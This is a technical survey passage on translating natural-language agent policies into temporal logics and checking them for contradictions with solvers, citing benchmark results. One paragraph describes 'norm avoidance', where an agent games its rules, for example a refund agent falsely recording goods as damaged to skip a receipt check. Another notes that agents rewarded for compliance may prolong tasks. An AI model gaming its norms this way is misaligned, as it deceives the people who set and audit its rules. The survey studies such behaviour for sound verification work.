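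Grounding errors matter for consistency because rules can conflict only through the symbols they share. Suppose that the deadline rule uses *refund*, but the model drafts the fraud department's rule with another symbol from the same system, *payout*:

G[0,20](request → F[0,3] refund)
G[0,20](request → G[0,4] ¬payout)

Both formulas have the right form, and the solver reports them as consistent because nothing connects *refund* to *payout*. The reverse error, using one symbol for two different events, can introduce a false conflict.

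### Numbers and conventions

Timed rules over numerical variables leave more room for error. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, list units, durations and thresholds among the difficulties of translating into STL. For example, a requirement to be above 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more within half an hour becomes

F[0,1800](altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89),

with time in seconds, altitude in metres and speed in metres per second. In their benchmark of 28,880 English and Chinese requirements, 73 per cent need at least one such calculation. Their system lets the language model call small programs for the arithmetic. They also score the skeleton of a formula separately from the complete formula, because a draft can have every operator right and a wrong number. In a consistency check, a small numerical error can be enough to reverse the verdict, as one extra step did for the irrigation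 rules.

Recent general-purpose models still make many errors by benchmark standards. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 twenty examples and asked it to translate instructions into STL and LTL. On STL, its error rate was 42 per cent for formulas with at most two basic conditions and 55 per cent for formulas with four or more. A much smaller model trained on such data was wrong about 2 per cent of the time.

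Part of that gap probably reflects conventions. In the benchmark, 114 instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas, so no translator can match all of them. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, found a similar effect with a system that looks up similar sentences and their formulas before it translates. On 36 hard sentences, it matched the expert's formula 75 per cent of the time, but 15 of the sentences had the same structure as examples in its collection. Without the overlapping examples, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, or 64 per cent if other plausible readings counted as correct.

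One of these sentences is "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually". The expert read this as "whenever a and b are not both true". Without the overlapping examples, the system translated it as "whenever a and b are both false". If an agent must alert staff whenever "the login and the fraud check are not complete", the expert's reading requires an alert when either step is missing, while the system's requires one only when both are. When the researchers changed the formula stored with the example, the system's translation changed to match. A company could use this to make a translator follow the company's own conventions, but an error in a stored example would spread to every similar rule.

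### What happens after a contradiction

Several systems run a solver on the drafts before anyone uses them. They differ in what happens when the solver finds a contradiction.

LTLGuard, by Andresel and colleagues, is meant for language models small enough to run on a company's own computers. It restricts the model's output to valid LTL syntax and passes the drafts to BLACK, the LTL solver mentioned in connection with tableaux. The researchers tested the consistency check on three sentences: "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made". The third sentence, like the added condition F[0,20] request, requires that a request occur. They then reworded the second sentence in five ways.

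| Wording of the second sentence | What the model drafted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "requests will not be granted"; "requests are not granted" | the correct formulas | real conflict found |
| "no request shall be granted"; "requests shall not be granted" | "there are never any requests" | contradiction found, but for the wrong reason |
| "requests are never granted"; "requests will never be granted" | the correct formulas, joined by "or" in one of two configurations | conflict lost in that configuration |

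With the wordings in the middle row, translation loses the real conflict and introduces a false one. The solver's verdict happens to be right, and the mistake is visible only in the unsatisfiable core, which consists of the drafts of "no request shall be granted" and "some request will be made". Those two sentences do not contradict each other in English. Comparing every core with the original sentences is therefore a simple way to catch mistranslations. The error in the last row is easier to prevent, because the language model can translate each rule separately and ordinary code can join the formulas with ∧.

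When LTLGuard finds a contradiction, it shows the engineer the conflicting requirements and the core. It also returns both to the language model, which tries to remove the conflict automatically. The published experiments do not test this repair, and it can hide real conflicts. If the English rules contradict each other, every faithful translation of them is contradictory too, so a repair that makes the formulas consistent must misstate at least one rule. Automatic repair is appropriate only for false conflicts, and the solver cannot distinguish these from real ones. An engineer should therefore see the core before the model changes anything.

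*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports how a satisfiability check and automatic repair affect the meaning of translated requirements, including how many mistranslations the check catches. A language model first rewrites each requirement in a restricted English, such as "always, if p, then eventually q". Ordinary code converts this to LTL, and a solver rejects contradictions and tautologies. The system checks each formula separately, so it can't find conflicts between rules. The training and test data contain more than 200,000 requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace, medical devices and finance.

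About 86 per cent of the outputs passed the checks, but only 28 per cent were equivalent to the reference formula. The wrong outputs break down as follows:

| Fault | Share of wrong outputs | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Not a valid formula | 8.7% | yes |
| Contradiction | 12.3% | yes |
| Tautology | 7.4% | yes |
| Satisfiable and not trivial, but with another meaning | 71.6% | no |

About two-thirds of the formulas that pass are wrong, calculated from either set of figures, though the two sets differ slightly on how many pass. In a sample of 100 undetected errors, 41 had an operator in the wrong place, such as (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Another 28 came from confusing "until" with a related operator, and 26 involved wrong propositions or grounding.

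When a formula fails a check, the system makes small edits, such as adding a bracket or inserting a missing operator, until the formula passes. This worked for 87 per cent of the failed outputs, but only 18 per cent of the repaired formulas were equivalent to the reference, compared with 29 per cent of those that needed no repair. The other 82 per cent of the repaired formulas were still wrong, but they no longer had a visible fault to distinguish them from other formulas that had passed.

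Training can have a similar side effect. Quansah and Bonnah reward the model for formulas that are valid, satisfiable and not trivial. The reward raised the overall share of equivalent formulas from 18 to 28 per cent, but it also discourages correct translations of contradictory requirements. This may not matter much for single sentences, which rarely contradict themselves, but a model trained this way on whole sets of rules would learn to remove real conflicts in translation.

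*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracted 427 different rules from four documents, including parts of the EU AI Act and the US privacy rule for health data. The rules are structured records with fields for conditions and exceptions, not temporal formulas. An optional step uses an SMT solver to look for pairs of rules that apply to the same situation, where one rule requires what the other forbids. The system flags these pairs for analysts to resolve and does not change them. The researchers evaluated other parts of the system but not this step.

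The system does make automatic changes at an earlier stage. One language model looks for faults in each rule, including conflicts between a requirement and its own exceptions, and another edits the rule to remove them. With GPT-5-mini, the edits slightly raised the requirements' similarity to those written by human annotators, from 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, similarity fell from 0.40 to 0.27. A language model assigned these scores, so they are approximate, but the drop suggests that a weak model's edits can change a rule's meaning.

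Datla and colleagues also list recurring errors that could affect a consistency check. The system sometimes drops or softens qualifiers, and it can confuse "may", "should" and "shall". If "the agent may offer a gift card" becomes an obligation, it conflicts with "never offer gift cards to business customers", although the original sentences are compatible.

### Contradictory commands for a robot

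In *Natural-Language to Nav2* (October 2026), Chae, Seo and colleagues tested how often contradictions survive translation. In their system, a language model converts an operator's command to a warehouse robot into a structured policy, which lists destinations, zones to cross, zones to avoid and any time limits. Ordinary code then checks the policy for internal conflicts and for conflicts with restrictions already in force. If it finds one, it rejects the whole policy rather than deleting one side of the conflict, and the robot keeps its previous mission.

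The researchers wrote 100 contradictory commands, 20 of each of five kinds. The commands told the robot to both cross and avoid a zone, declared a zone both open and closed, named two different final destinations, gave conflicting instructions for the same event, or set conflicting restrictions for overlapping periods. The table also shows the results for 150 ordinary commands. "Recognised" means that the translator itself rejected the command as contradictory, and "blocked" means that some part of the system rejected it.

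| Translator | Contradictions recognised (of 100) | Contradictions blocked (of 100) | Ordinary commands correct (of 150) | Ordinary commands wrong but accepted (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based parser | 24 | 24 | 44 | 101 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 45 | 96 | 107 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77 | 97 | 122 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 99 | 141 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 100 | 142 | 3 |

Llama recognised the conflict in 18 of the 20 commands with two final destinations, but in only 3 of those with conflicting instructions for an event and 2 of those with overlapping time periods. The system blocked most of the rest, so a separate check is useful. The "blocked" column counts rejections for any reason, so it may overstate how many conflicts the code found. With Llama, the same code also rejected 23 of the 150 ordinary commands.

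The rule-based parser, which looks for fixed keywords, let 76 contradictory commands through. Chae and colleagues examined failures in which the robot had to both cross and avoid the same zone, or in which time periods overlapped. In each case, the translation had left at least one of the conflicting requirements out of the policy, so the code could not detect the conflict. The language models also left out requirements. Across the four models, the system accepted 40 wrong policies for ordinary commands, and 6 of these omitted a zone or person the robot was supposed to avoid.

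The best result, 100 out of 100, comes from a model with only nine billion parameters, so current large models would probably also do well on these commands. But each contradiction was within a single command. A conflict between rules from different departments is harder to notice, especially if it depends on the length of several time limits. A developer can easily adapt the test by adding deliberate contradictions to a real set of rules, running the whole set through the translator and the solver, and counting how many the solver misses. This gives an estimate of how often translation loses a conflict.

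### Looking for conflicts in the text

A language model can also check the English rules for conflicts directly. This avoids missing a conflict because a rule was translated into the wrong formula, though the model can still misread a sentence.

Language models can check rules for consistency well when the conflict is plain. *Can You Check That?* (Masood and Nofal, 2026) tested them on 500 sets of rules about computer networks, some of which contained a contradictory pair such as "Geneva cannot reach this address range" and "this address range is accessible from Geneva". GPT-5.5 gave the right answer for every set, and the best small model for 84 per cent of them. The researchers then combined seven small models with a 43-line program that extracts each place and address range from the sentences and looks for direct contradictions. This system was right 98.6 per cent of the time and sent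 only 16 per cent of the sets to GPT-5.5. None of the example conflicts involves timing, and a reader can find each one by comparing two sentences.

A reader can miss a conflict that depends on how rules work together. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) describes two rules for writing software. Their texts do not overlap, but following one rule silently overturned a decision recorded in the other. Mitsui asked two language models to reconcile the rules from their text. Neither found the problem in any of five attempts, whereas running the program on a stored test input revealed it immediately. This is only one pair of rules, but the irrigation rules are similar in that nothing in their wording suggests a conflict.

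The two methods therefore complement each other. If the language model finds a conflict in the text but the solver finds the formulas consistent, the translation may have lost the conflict. If only the solver finds a conflict, either the translation introduced it or it is too subtle to see in the text. The unsatisfiable core then shows the developer which sentences to reread.

### Checking what a draft means

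None of these checks detects a formula that is consistent but has the wrong meaning. To find such an error, someone has to compare the formula with what the sentence was meant to say, and several methods make this comparison easier.

Back-translation turns the formula back into English so that a person or a language model can compare it with the original sentence. Wang and colleagues tested an automated version on GPT-5.2's STL translations, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. When one wrong and one right translation were picked at random, the judge's score marked the wrong one as more suspicious 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Translating each instruction five times and measuring disagreement did about as well, at 66 per cent, and combining the two methods reached 71 per cent. The methods worked much better for a different logic with a translator trained for it, where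 the combined score reached 92 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also used the combined score to decide which translations to accept. They set the threshold so that, on average, at most 10 per cent of all instructions would produce a formula that was both accepted and wrong. The system then accepted 35 per cent of the STL translations, so up to 10 of every 35 accepted formulas could be wrong. For safety rules, the score is more useful for deciding what a person should review first than for replacing the review.

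A solver can take over part of the comparison. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) presents VeriMed, a system for medical-device software that translates a formula into English, turns that English into a second formula, and uses an SMT solver to test whether the two are equivalent. This avoids relying on a language model's opinion about whether two sentences match. But a wrong formula can survive the round trip. Suppose that a model drafts "refund every request within three steps" as

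G[0,20] F[0,3] refund.

One configuration that Andresel and colleagues tested made this kind of mistake with "every message is eventually delivered". An accurate back-translation of the faulty refund formula is "from step 0 to step 20, there is always a refund now or within the next three steps", and translating that sentence accurately gives the same formula. The solver reports that the formulas are equivalent, although they require the agent to pay refunds that nobody requested. The error is obvious only to someone who compares the back-translation with the original sentence.

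Translating the original sentence several times avoids this problem, because each draft starts from the policy's own wording. According to Mitsui, VeriMed also does this. It translated each of 64 requirements five times, and the solver found drafts that were not equivalent for 12 of them. Disagreement between drafts is a good warning sign, but drafts that agree are often wrong too. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, 78 per cent of the STL translations were wrong when the five samples disagreed, and 37.5 per cent were wrong when they agreed.

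Repeated samples from one model can share the same misreading, so it is better to use different models. Mitsui cites a study of ambiguous programming tasks in which two programs behaved differently on 28 per cent of inputs when the same model wrote both, and on 57 per cent when different models wrote them. The same advice applies to MANTRA's checks and world model.

If two drafts φ and ψ are not equivalent, the solver can return a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or one that satisfies ψ ∧ ¬φ. The developer can then ask the policy's author about that trace. For instance, "every request is followed by a refund within three steps" might mean either of these:

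G[0,20](request → F[0,3] refund)
G[0,20](request → F[1,3] refund)

A trace with a request at step 5 and a single refund, also at step 5, satisfies the first formula and breaks the second. With bounded formulas, the solver finds such a trace whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. The author can then decide, without knowing any logic, whether the agent may pay in the same step as the request. Mitsui uses the same idea for software. A language model writes two programs that differ on one open question, and the developer keeps an input only if the programs give different results on it. This produced a usable input for 92.5 per cent of the questions.

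Judging a single trace is also a much smaller task than judging a formula, because the reviewer only has to decide whether one sequence of events is acceptable. *STL* (2023) describes an experiment in which 62 adults had to decide whether a temporal logic specification of 17 to 49 symbols would always lead to a win for one team in a game of capture the flag. To answer "yes" correctly, a participant had to rule out every losing plan that the specification allowed. People who know temporal logic also make mistakes with much shorter formulas, as the survey by Dokhanchi and colleagues showed with the requirement about a car's speed.

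People can help a great deal when they can check a translation part by part. The tool nl2spec shows users how it translated each part of a sentence and lets them correct the parts. Andresel and colleagues quote results showing that its accuracy with OpenAI's Codex model on 36 hard sentences rose from 44 per cent for the first translations to 86 per cent after corrections.

An ordinary witness may not reveal the error, though. For the draft F[0,21] login, the solver might return an acceptable trace in which the customer logs in and the agent then pays the refund. The developer needs to look for a trace that the rule should forbid. If the developer adds the condition that a refund comes before any login, the solver immediately returns such a trace, which shows that the draft is too weak. Better still, the developer can write two short traces for each English rule, one that obeys it and one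 that breaks it, before any model drafts the formula.

Reviewers can't answer a question about every possible ambiguity. Mitsui planted an open question in programming requirements and asked a model to review them for open questions. The model found the planted question in all 30 reviews, but it listed a median of seven questions per review, and only 17 per cent of its questions concerned the planted one. Comparing drafts with a solver shortens the list, because it leaves only the readings that lead to different formulas.

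The developer can further reduce the number of questions the author must answer by running the consistency check under each combination of readings. Both readings of the refund sentence above conflict with "after a request, no refund for the next 4 steps". The conflict exists whichever reading the author intended, so the developer can report it before anyone settles the ambiguity. If the verdict depends on the reading, the author has to say which one they intended first.

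## What bounded formulas cannot express

Bounded formulas cannot faithfully express some safety rules, even when the policy's author has settled every ambiguity. In the discrete-time STL that Zamponi and colleagues check, a formula describes one trace, up to a fixed step, using a fixed list of variables. A rule that exceeds these limits must either be expressed in a richer logic, where checking consistency may be harder or impossible, or be approximated, which can give the wrong verdict.

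### "Never" without an end date

Suppose that an agent keeps a log of its payments. The auditors want the agent never to delete the log, and the privacy team wants it deleted within 365 days. These rules plainly contradict each other. But if one step is a day and the developer cuts "never" off after 100 days, the rules become

G[0,100] ¬delete
F[0,365] delete

and the solver reports that they are consistent. Its witness deletes the log on day 101.

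Extending the first interval to 365 reveals the conflict. If a contradictory set of rules contains only prohibitions and deadlines, some finite horizon always reveals the contradiction, but the developer doesn't know how long a horizon is needed. Suppose the rules make ten propositions the binary digits of a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one each day, and another rule forbids the counter from reaching 1,023. The rules conflict only on day 1,023. With thirty digits, the corresponding conflict comes after about a billion days, although the rules are only a few times longer.

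A repeating witness can sometimes settle the question. If a condition with horizon h must hold at every step forever, the developer can ask for a trace in which the h steps starting at some step j match the h steps starting at an earlier step i. If the condition holds at every step before j, the agent can repeat steps i through j − 1 indefinitely without violating the condition. The condition in the refund agent's deadline rule has horizon 3, so three matching steps are enough. Failing to find a repeating trace of a given length does not settle the question, because a longer one may exist.

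Adding a deadline to an "eventually" can create a conflict, rather than hide one as cutting off an "always" can. For example, "every request eventually gets a refund" is compatible with "after a request, no refund for the next four steps". If the developer replaces "eventually" with "within three steps", the two rules conflict whenever somebody asks for a refund.

LTL has both operators without time limits, and its satisfiability problem is decidable. It remains decidable with numerical conditions that each concern a single step, because a program can work out in advance which of them can be true together.

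### Events between time steps

Suppose a warehouse vehicle must never exceed 10 km/h. In discrete-time STL, a signal has values only at whole-number steps. If a step is one second, the vehicle could be moving at 9 km/h at two successive readings and reach 12 km/h between them, and the trace would still satisfy the rule.

Shorter steps reduce this problem, and a safety margin can remove it if the developer knows how quickly the speed can change. If it changes by at most 2 km/h per second, a limit of 9 km/h at each reading is enough, because the vehicle can gain at most 1 km/h in the half second after a reading and must lose it again before the next one. But the margin also forbids some safe behaviour. For example, a rule that requires 9.5 km/h at some point contradicts the stricter limit even though it is compatible with the real one.

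Continuous-time STL can express the original rule directly. Melani and colleagues point out that STL satisfiability is still decidable when all intervals are bounded and none is a single point.

### The case for finite horizons and discrete time

Melani and colleagues defend both restrictions by arguing that missions end and that digital hardware samples the world in steps. Dantas and colleagues make a similar assumption when they define a language-model agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions.

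The defence works well for a customer-service session limited to, say, 50 tool calls, because "never" and "not in the next 50 calls" then allow exactly the same sessions. If each call is a step, the agent also does nothing between steps.

Checking a single session fails when a duty or a resource outlasts the session. Suppose the agent must create a backup in every session, may never delete one, and has room for 10,000 backups. A check of one session finds no problem, but the agent can't obey the rules in session 10,001. Discrete time is also a poor fit when something other than the agent can act between two calls. For example, a colleague might edit a file after the agent has checked it and before the agent sends it.

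Neither argument helps with the remaining limits, which have little to do with time.

### Every customer, however many there are

A developer can express "answer every customer within three steps" for a hundred customers by writing the formula a hundred times, once for each customer. No bounded formula covers an unlimited number of customers, because each formula has a finite list of variables. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) give a vacuum-cleaning robot the rule that it must not injure humans. They write the rule with "for all x" in front, a quantifier that is not part of LTL. Their simulation contains only one human, so an ordinary LTL formula is enough there.

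Checking a fixed number of customers can miss a conflict. Suppose the agent can answer one customer per step and must answer each question in the step it is asked or one of the next three. If five customers ask at once, the agent can answer only four of them in time, so the rules conflict. The same rules pass a consistency check with four customers.

First-order temporal logic allows "for all" and "there exists" over customers, files and other objects. Satisfiability is undecidable in this logic because it is already undecidable in first-order logic without time. But many bounded rules avoid this problem. Suppose each rule starts with "for every customer" and none requires another object to exist, which rules out "every customer has a case worker". Deleting customers from a witness then can't break any rule, so the solver needs to consider only as many customers as the developer's query mentions,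 though the developer still has to think of asking about five customers at once.

### Rules that compare several runs

Checking the rule "secret data must not influence the output" requires comparing traces. Consider three loan assistants that can see an applicant's medical history. One approves everybody and another rejects everybody, so neither uses the medical history. The third breaks the rule by approving healthy applicants and rejecting the rest. Each trace of the third assistant is also a possible trace of one of the other two, so any formula that judges traces one at a time and allows the first two assistants must also allow the third.

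Rules about sets of runs are known as hyperproperties, a term that Clarkson and Schneider coined in 2008. The logic HyperLTL expresses many of them by adding "for all traces" (∀) and "there exists a trace" (∃) to LTL. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives this example, in which *l* is the public input, *o* is the output, and π and π′ are traces:

∀π ∀π′ ((l in π ↔ l in π′) → G(o in π ↔ o in π′)).

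Any two runs with the same public input at the start must always have the same output, whatever the secret data.

A developer can approximate this with two copies of every variable in a single signal, one copy for each run:

(l₁ ↔ l₂) → G[0,20](o₁ ↔ o₂).

The formula is useful for testing an agent on pairs of runs, though it does not constrain step 21. It adds little to a consistency check by itself, because the solver can satisfy it by making the two runs identical. This is another case of vacuous satisfaction, and the fix is to require the two runs to have different secrets.

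In HyperLTL, the order of the quantifiers determines whether a program can check such rules for consistency.

| Quantifiers over traces | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| only "for all", or only "there exists" | PSPACE-complete, like LTL |
| "there exists" followed by "for all" | EXPSPACE-complete |
| "for all" followed by "there exists" | undecidable in general |

Finkbeiner and Hahn proved these results in *Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016). The rule above, combined with the requirement for two runs with different secrets, belongs in the second row. Noninference, another secrecy rule, belongs in the third row. For every run, it requires another run with the same public input and output in which a dummy value replaces the secret.

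Noninference on its own is simple enough to be decidable, but developers usually need to combine it with ordinary rules about what the agent does. Beutner, Carral and colleagues (2022) found in *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* that many such combinations are undecidable, though some are decidable.

*The Keys to Decidable HyperLTL Satisfiability* (Mascle and Zimmermann, 2019) showed that limiting the number of runs makes the problem decidable again. Requiring only that the number be finite is not enough. *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable* (2023) showed that the problem remains undecidable even for finite sets of runs that eventually repeat.

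Time limits on all the operators also help if every variable is either true or false, because only finitely many traces then differ before the horizon. However, the refund rule has two propositions and 24 steps, which allow 4^24 traces and 2^(4^24) sets of traces. In practice, a solver would search for a small set of traces that satisfies the rules. If it found none, the rules could still be consistent, because a larger set might satisfy them.

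### Probabilities

Bounded formulas cannot express a requirement such as "The chance that a refund goes to the wrong account must be at most one in a thousand," because it depends on how likely different runs are. A formula is checked against a single trace, which either contains a mistake or doesn't.

The closest bounded rule is a different requirement because it limits the number of mistakes, for example to one in any 1,000 refunds. If mistakes are independent, an agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 meets the original rule but makes two or more mistakes in about 26 per cent of batches of 1,000 refunds. An agent with twice that error rate breaks the original rule but makes at most one mistake in about 41 per cent of batches.

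Dropping the probabilities can also create a conflict. Suppose a bank wants its agent to approve at least half of all applications within a day and to send at least 40 per cent to a human review that takes two days. The agent can do both by approving some applications and sending others to review. Without the percentages, the rules require every application to be approved within a day and also sent to the two-day review, which is impossible. If the bank raises the first figure to 70 per cent, the rules conflict even with the percentages, because the two groups add up to at least 110 per cent.

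Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL) can state thresholds like these. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses it for an agent with a duty to reach a checkpoint with probability at least 0.7. PCTL doesn't replace LTL, because each can express rules that the other can't (*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2025). No algorithm can decide for every PCTL formula whether at least one finite system satisfies it. The bank's rules are much easier to check because, with a finite horizon and true-or-false variables, a solver only has to assign a probability to each of finitely many traces.

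### What a group of agents can bring about

A company may want to be sure that its payments agent and its approvals agent can't move money together without a human. A log with no transfers doesn't prove this, because the agents may have been able to make one. The bounded rule G[0,20] ¬transfer forbids transfers but doesn't remove the agents' ability to make them, which matters if an attacker gains control of both.

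Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL) has an operator for abilities. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p means that the agents in group A have a strategy that eventually makes p true, whatever everyone else does. With *transfer* for a payment without human approval, the company's rule is

¬⟨⟨payments, approvals⟩⟩F transfer.

Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, give the example of a drone and a rover, each able to guarantee its own eventual return to base. The correct formula has a separate ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ operator for each machine. A formula that put both in one group would be weaker, because each could then rely on the other's help.

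A developer who has a model of the system can run a separate realizability check for each group, with a time limit on the goal. Each check covers only one group's ability to reach one goal, so it can't determine whether several claims about ability are compatible, such as "either agent can stop a payment, but neither can make one alone". ATL can express both claims in one formula, and satisfiability is decidable even for the full version of the logic. *HyperATL* (2022) cites a proof that this problem is complete for doubly exponential time.

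### Permissions and exceptions

Policies for agents also contain norms, which are obligations, prohibitions and permissions. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) distinguishes norms from other constraints mainly by the fact that an agent can break a norm without making the system inconsistent. A norm separates legal from illegal behaviour, and the policy may continue to apply after a violation.

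Consider two rules for the refund agent:

G[0,20](¬receipt → ¬refund)
G[0,20](damaged → refund)

If a customer returns damaged goods without a receipt, no action obeys both. A plain conjunction is true only of traces that never break any rule, so with this case added, the solver reports a contradiction. A shop assistant would ask which rule takes priority. If the rule about damaged goods does, the developer can write the exception into the other rule:

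G[0,20]((¬receipt ∧ ¬damaged) → ¬refund).

The formulas are now consistent, but the developer had to edit an old rule to add a new one. This becomes laborious with many rules, especially when exceptions have their own exceptions.

Permissions cause a different problem. The rule "The agent may pay a refund without a receipt if a manager approves" requires nothing, so no trace can violate it. Translating it as F[0,20] refund turns the permission into a requirement to pay a refund at some point between times 0 and 20.

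Governatori uses an imaginary privacy act to show how this mistake spreads. The act forbids collecting personal data without a court order, but destroying the data unread makes up for the offence. It also forbids anyone who isn't permitted to collect personal data from collecting medical data.

| Situation | Status |
|---|---|
| court order | compliant |
| no court order, collects nothing | compliant |
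| no court order, collects only personal data and destroys it unread | weakly compliant |
| no court order, collects personal data and does not destroy it | violation |
| no court order, collects medical data | violation |

Governatori's LTL translation treats "permitted" as "will eventually happen". It accepts a run in which somebody collects personal and medical data without a court order and then destroys the personal data. The formula meant to protect medical data is "if nobody ever collects personal data, nobody ever collects medical data", which is trivially true in any run where somebody collects personal data.

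Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation, not in temporal logic. They write one LTL formula for compliant runs, one for weakly compliant runs and one for violations, and every run satisfies exactly one of them. Their formulas also work with time limits, and they note that a real law would set a deadline for destroying the data. Bounded formulas can therefore describe all three statuses. But a developer who joins the norms into a single formula loses the ranking of the statuses, because that formula can only be true or false.

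Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no LTL formula can represent an obligation itself if the formula must be true of exactly the runs that comply. A run that complies with "p is obligatory" also complies with its negation, "p is not obligatory", because the negation is a permission and a run can't violate a permission. If complying with a norm were the same as making its formula true, the run would make both a formula and its negation true, which is impossible.

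They also show how to describe the compliant runs. Their algorithm tests every combination of propositions with a program for defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. It then writes an ordinary LTL formula that forbids the combinations that break a norm. All the priorities are already resolved in this formula, so a developer could limit its "always" operators to a horizon and pass it to a consistency checker. However, the number of combinations doubles with each proposition and exceeds a million with twenty.

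Exceptions also give an agent a way around its rules. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) studies "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms much as other agents game their rewards. The refund agent might record goods as damaged so that it no longer needs a receipt, and a consistency checker would accept that behavior as a valid witness.

### Duties that arise when another duty is broken

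Suppose that the refund agent must never disclose a customer's data, and that if it does, it must notify the customer within three steps:

G[0,20] ¬disclose
G[0,20](disclose → F[0,3] notify)

The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when the agent breaks another rule. The two formulas are consistent, but the first implies the second, so a redundancy check would mark the duty to notify for deletion. After a disclosure, the conjunction is false whether or not the agent notifies the customer, so it gives the agent no reason to notify. If the developer adds F[0,20] disclose to avoid a vacuous answer, the solver reports a contradiction.

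The classic example is Chisholm's paradox, which *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) describes as one of the most discussed problems in deontic logic. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These four statements make sense together, but replacing "ought to" with "does" makes the first and last contradict each other.

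Replacing the conjunction with standard deontic logic separates what ought to happen from what does happen, but standard deontic logic also assumes that nobody has both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. Two conflicting duties are therefore still a contradiction, which implies that everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this "normative explosion".

Weights are a more practical remedy. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) gives each norm a positive weight and adds up the weights of the broken ones, assuming the worst case compatible with the available information. Suppose the norm against disclosing data has weight 10 and the norm requiring notification has weight 3. An agent that discloses data and notifies the customer scores 10, while one that discloses it without notifying them scores 13. Lower scores are better, so notifying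 is better for any positive weights. When several norms interact, however, the result depends on the chosen weights.

Developers can also combine weights with bounded formulas. The developer gives each rule a variable that is true if the agent breaks the rule, and Z3 searches for a trace that minimizes the total weight of the broken rules. The problem remains decidable, and when rules contradict each other, the developer gets this trace instead of only an unsatisfiable core. The weight of a broken rule counts once, however often the agent breaks it, unless the developer adds a variable for each step.

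### A robot that weighs its norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz assign weights to the norms of the simulated vacuum-cleaning robot: keep all rooms clean (weight 1), do not interrupt people who are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200) and prevent injuries to humans (40,000). The robot cannot obey the first norm all the time, because the human keeps making messes and the robot has to recharge. A planner that maximises the probability of obeying every norm therefore cannot distinguish between behaviours, since this probability is zero whatever the robot does.

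Their planner instead lets the robot suspend a norm at any step, for a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Penalties are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, and the planner looks for behaviour with the lowest expected total.

| Situation | What the robot does | Cost | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| a puddle that could damage the robot but dries in three steps | waits | 2.97 | 200 for vacuuming |
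| broken glass, with no way to warn the human | vacuums and is damaged | 200 | at least 5,001 for leaving the glass |
| broken glass, and the human may be on the phone | warns the human and leaves the glass | 103.96 | 200 for vacuuming |

All three decisions look sensible, but the last depends heavily on the discount factor. Leaving a room dirty forever carries a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so the robot chooses that over damage with a penalty of 200. With a factor of 0.996, the total would be 250 and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future violations is debatable. Their method also takes time and memory exponential in the number of norms, and they tested it with at most four.

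### Training agents to follow norms

Other researchers build norms into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a program for defeasible deontic logic to penalise the agent whenever an action breaks a norm. The program computes in linear time which norms apply in a situation, but it doesn't search for a whole trace that obeys them.

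Neufeld tested the method on a small version of the game Pac-Man with a norm against eating the ghost, which normally earns extra points. An agent trained only to score points ate 0.85 ghosts per game, and training with penalties reduced this to 0.14. When a supervisor blocked forbidden moves during play, the agent trained only for points ate no ghosts, but its win rate fell from 69 to 47 per cent. With both penalties and the supervisor, the agent won 86 per cent of its games and ate almost no ghosts. At least in this game, blocking worked best for an agent that had already learned to plan around the norm.

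The method could not handle contrary-to-duty obligations. If the agent was supposed to take action a, or action b if it did not take a, it received the same penalty for b as for any other wrong action. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, solve this by writing a temporal formula for each way of breaking a norm and attaching a penalty to it. An agent that breaks the first duty then still has a reason to obey the second. Penalising violations also works better than rewarding compliance, because an agent rewarded for compliance may prolong a task to collect more rewards.

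These penalties needed tuning by trial and error. A later paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan), treats each norm as a separate objective and calculates penalties that respect a given order of priority. If the norms never conflict, the best policy minimises the violations of every norm at once, with later violations counting for less. If they do conflict, somebody has to supply the order, and a consistency check on the plain formulas can show which norms need ordering.

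### Words without a measurable condition

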